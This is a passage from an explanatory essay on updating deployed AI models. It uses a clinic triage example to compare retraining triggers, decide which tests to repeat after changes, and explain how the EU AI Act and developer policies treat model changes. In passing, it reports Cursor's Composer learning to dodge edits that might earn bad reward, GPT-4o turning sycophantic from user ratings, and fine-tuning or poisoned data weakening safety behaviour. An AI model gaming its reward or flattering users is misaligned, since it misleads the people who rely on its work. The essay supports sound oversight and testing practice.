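The argument shows that developers have to update their models, but not that updates must be automatic or go into use untested. A developer can train a new version on recent data, test it while the old one keeps working, and then switch. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can count as continual adaptation, but object that people usually decide when it happens. That is a problem if the world changes faster than people can respond. In the emergency department, however, monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly retraining on the study's measure of calibration, so taking a few weeks to test a new version would probably have done little harm.

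Their condition about the reward is also harder to meet than it looks. User feedback, such as the clicks and accepted suggestions they treat as reliable, can teach a model the wrong behaviour. Cursor's Composer learned to avoid edits that might earn a bad reward, and users' ratings helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. In a clinic, the reward may also arrive too late. Confirmed diagnoses took two to eight weeks to reach Kopanitsa's diagnostic system.

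Behdin and colleagues' strongest commercial example is the ride company Lyft, whose matching system learns from completed rides. Lyft reported over $30 million in extra yearly revenue, along with faster pickups. Before releasing the system globally, it ran experiments that alternated between the old and new systems. The example supports continual learning with careful tests, but revenue is weak evidence about safety. Behdin and colleagues also recommend continual validation and a fallback policy, and the fallback is useful only if somebody has tested it and kept it fixed.

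### What should trigger an update

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the timing of updates as a trade-off between the resources retraining uses and the harm mistakes cause. *When to Retrain* (2026) adds that the old model keeps making predictions while the developer prepares its replacement. The best choice of retraining trigger therefore depends on how quickly each one responds and how much work its false alarms cause.

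| Trigger | Delay | False alarms | Needs labelled outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Up to the whole interval between updates | Some updates will be unnecessary | No, though retraining usually does |
| Measured error | Until outcomes arrive for enough cases | Few, if the sample is large | Yes |
| Shift in inputs | Often a day or less | Many, because some shifts are harmless | No |
| Incident | Until somebody notices and reports harm | Some, because one bad result can be chance | Only for the case in question |
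| Security flaw | Until somebody discovers the flaw | Some, because the flaw may not affect this system | No |

Suppose a new booking app changes how patients word their messages to the clinic, and the triage model's error rate rises from 5% to 8%. At 10,000 messages a day, that is 300 extra errors a day. Preparing and testing a new version takes 30 days.

If the clinic retrains every 90 days, the change will come on average 45 days before the next retraining is scheduled to start. The extra errors will then last 75 days and add up to 22,500.

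To measure errors, the clinic could check 350 random messages a week against doctors' findings, which arrive two weeks later. An alarm set at 26 or more errors would go off by chance in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. After the change, the first full week of messages would have about a 68% chance of triggering the alarm. If it did, the alarm would come on day 21, so the extra errors would last 51 days and total 15,300.

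A program could instead compare 20 features of each day's messages, such as their length, with those of past messages. It might detect the change after one day, which would reduce the extra errors to 9,300. But if each comparison has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the program will raise at least one on 18% of ordinary days (1 − 0.99²⁰), or about 66 days a year.

Most of the remaining 9,300 errors happen while the clinic prepares the update. An early alarm is therefore most useful if it also triggers temporary protection. If nurses took over the messages after the first day, the clinic would have only about 300 extra errors.

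Studies reach different conclusions about whether a shift in inputs is a good reason to retrain. Vela and colleagues found models that stayed accurate despite drifting data, and concluded that drift alone should not trigger retraining. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) cites work showing that retraining does not necessarily help after a detected shift. But *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of hospital data that included the COVID-19 pandemic, found that updates triggered by shifts worked better than updates at fixed intervals. These results are compatible, because a pandemic is a much larger disruption than the gradual changes in Vela and colleagues' data.

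A shift alarm is best used as a reason to investigate. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause before retraining. For example, if laboratory results have started to arrive late, the hospital should repair the data feed. A retrained model might learn to predict without those results, and could then fail when they arrive on time again.

Security flaws need a faster response because attackers may exploit them before a full test can finish. If the flaw is in the serving software, the operator can restrict access, install the fix, and compare the system's answers to saved requests with those it gave before the fix. The operator can then restore full service and run the longer tests afterwards.

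### Working out which tests to repeat

Repeating every test after every change is safe but often too slow. An impact analysis identifies which tests a change has made unreliable. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, describes this as connecting each change to the claims, assumptions and tests it affects. The changes it lists include fine-tuning, recalibrated sensors, software updates, new users and newly discovered hazards.

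Suppose the clinic lends some patients a fingertip sensor that measures their blood oxygen and sends the readings with their messages. The clinic could consider three changes: a new make of sensor, fine-tuning on polite replies that contain nothing harmful, and a system prompt that asks for shorter answers. It could first record its main claims about the system as follows.

| Claim | Assumption behind it | Test | Changes that affect it |
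|---|---|---|---|
| The system finds at least 98% of urgent messages | Messages and readings resemble the test cases | 3,000 labelled cases | Sensor, fine-tuning, prompt |
| It never recommends a dose | The model follows its instructions, and the filter catches its mistakes | 300 requests for a dose, 20 attempts each | Fine-tuning, prompt |
| The filter alone blocks replies that name a dose | The model's replies resemble those in the test | 5,000 stored replies | Fine-tuning, prompt |
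| The system remembers allergies | The model writes and reads its notes correctly | Simulated patients over 50 conversations | Fine-tuning, prompt |
| Oxygen readings are accurate to within 2 percentage points | Patients use the make of sensor that the clinic tested | Comparison with blood tests | Sensor |
| Searches find the right guideline | The index and the search method stay the same | 400 saved questions | None |

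The new sensor doesn't change the model's weights, but it can change what the model's input means. If it reads 2 points too high, a patient whose true oxygen level is 92% appears to have 94%. A model that has learned to treat levels below 93% as urgent will miss this patient. The clinic has to test the sensor, then the whole system on patients who use the sensor. If the sensor always reads 2 points too high, the clinic can subtract 2 from each reading and keep the model as it is. Earlier test results for patients without a sensor still apply.

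The fine-tuning affects every claim about what the model writes. The clinic has to repeat the dose tests because fine-tuning on even harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, as Fraser and colleagues found. It also has to test the filter again, although nobody has changed it, because the retrained model might write "take two of the blue ones", and the 5,000 stored replies may contain nothing like that. The sensor's accuracy and the guideline search do not depend on the model, so their test results still hold.

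The new system prompt doesn't change the weights' hash, but it affects the same claims as the fine-tuning. A model prompted to be brief may leave out the advice to call an ambulance. The clinic can undo the change at once, which limits how long a fault lasts, but it still needs to run the tests.

Memory is easy to overlook when deciding what to test again. Zhu and colleagues found that replacing the model that maintained an agent's memory could make the agent lose facts it had previously kept. Agents that stored and searched the original records were almost unaffected. A clinic that changes its model should therefore test the new one on existing patients' notes as well as on new conversations.

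An impact analysis can miss effects of a change if its list of assumptions is wrong or incomplete. The clinic can check the analysis by rerunning a few tests that the change should not have affected. If any result differs by more than the usual variation, the clinic has missed a connection and should test more widely. Tests that a computer can run overnight are usually worth repeating in full, so the analysis saves the most work on tests that need patients or doctors.

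### Why a small change to the weights can matter

It is tempting to test less after an update that barely moves the weights. But many small changes can add up. Suppose that one unit in a network multiplies 10,000 inputs by their weights and adds the results. Each input is either 1 or −1, and an update changes every weight by 0.001. If the changes are in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by

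0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1

If they all push the sum the same way, it moves by

0.001 × 10,000 = 10

Training follows gradients, so it coordinates the changes to the weights for the examples it uses, and these changes can have a similar effect on other inputs that activate the same units. Later layers can then enlarge the resulting difference. If each of 50 layers increases it by 10%, it becomes about 117 times as large (1.1⁵⁰).

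The distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how much testing an update needs. A small difference in the output can reverse a nearly tied decision, such as whether to refuse a request, and two networks with very different weights can give the same outputs.

### Changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also makes the amount of new assessment depend on what a change affects. Its strictest duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as systems that triage emergency patients. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

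A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A new make of sensor might therefore need no new assessment if the system still met the requirements, but the provider would have to test the system to find out. Anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. This could include a clinic that fine-tunes a product it has bought.

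Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's plans for medical devices. A provider could specify what data the system may learn from, which tests each version must pass and how much its performance may change, so that an assessor has specific conditions to check instead of a general statement that the system will keep improving.

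Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate feedback loops in which biased outputs could influence later inputs, or reduce them as far as possible, and to address any that remain. In the clinic, nurses could read a random sample of the messages marked as routine and correct some of the errors before the model learned from them.

These duties are not yet in force. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will come under them only if their design later changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to leave an old system unchanged even when an update would make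 it safer.

### New assessments of general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules, and their abilities can change even when their weights don't. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model can do more with extra computing time for each answer or access to new tools. They cite a method that let a four-billion-parameter Qwen model match larger reasoning models by spending more computation on its answers. An assessment before release may therefore miss what users later achieve with a frozen model. They also warn that if the weights change in use, forgetting or poisoned data could undo a model's safety training.

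The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models must fully assess the risks before release, and again if they have reason to believe that their justification for accepting those risks no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include further training, new tools, more computation per answer, new kinds of use, serious incidents and evidence that earlier tests were inaccurate. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must complete the assessment before releasing the change.

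Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* relies more on a regular schedule. Under version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it also explains how that model affects the analysis.

Neither approach works well for a model whose weights change continuously. A model updated every five hours would go through about 440 updates in three months and 880 in six, so Anthropic's report could describe a version that is hundreds of updates old. The extra trigger might not help, because a model can become more willing to answer dangerous requests without becoming more capable.

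The Code covers changes in a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, but only if they are material. Many small updates can add up to a material change, so the developer would need a fixed reference for comparison, such as the last fully assessed version. If the difference exceeded a limit set in advance, the developer could stop the updates and keep the current weights out of use until it had assessed them.
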